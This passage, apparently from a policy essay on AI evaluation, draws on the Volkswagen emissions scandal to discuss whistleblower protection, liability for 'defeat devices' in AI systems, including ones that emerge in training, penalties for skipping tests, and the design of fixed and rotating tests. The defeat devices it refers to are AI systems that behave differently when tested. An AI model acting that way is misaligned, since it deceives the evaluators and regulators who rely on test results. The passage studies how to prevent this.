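In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee defied supervisors' instructions and told regulators about the software. Salvador therefore recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers in AI companies, and notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021. Whistleblowing would work best against fraud or secret use of an uncertified model. An employee has much less to report if the company has merely stopped testing early.

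Legal responsibility is harder to assign when nobody designed the defeat device. Ferrara wants strict liability, which does not require proof of intent, for defeat devices that engineers put into AI systems, but leaves liability for those that emerge in training to later work.

Penalties can also discourage developers from testing. If a high danger score leads to a fine or a ban, a developer gains by not finding one. Fines for concealing results or skipping required tests do not have this effect, so penalties are best aimed at failures to test and report. A rule that does this needs to state clearly how much testing is enough.

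### The case for fixed tests

All of these remedies make testing less predictable or more complicated, and a fixed test has advantages. Because TNO could repeat the official procedure, it could show that the official road loads were too low. If every manufacturer had used its own test, a different result would not have shown that the official figures were wrong. AI evaluators differ in their assumptions about attackers, their scoring and their methods. Brundage and colleagues find that this makes comparisons between assessments difficult or even meaningless.

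A company also needs to know what the law requires before a court can punish it for falling short. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defends capability thresholds on similar practical grounds, because a model's abilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses. A rule based directly on risk might be closer to what the public cares about, but two experts could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

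Gasser and colleagues reply that every measure becomes less reliable once companies optimise for it, and that a better test only delays this. The NEDC partly supports them, but it was in use for 25 years, and for most of that time no European authority systematically compared its results with fuel use on the road. A fixed test with regular checks and an expiry date would have worked differently.

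The EU's on-road test for NOx fixes the emissions limit, the permitted temperatures and the mix of roads, but no two drives are the same. An AI test could likewise fix the skills, the scoring and the minimum effort while changing the questions. Its designers would have to show that each new set of questions is as hard as the last. Otherwise, a developer could blame a failure on an unusually hard set, and a pass might only mean that the questions were easy.
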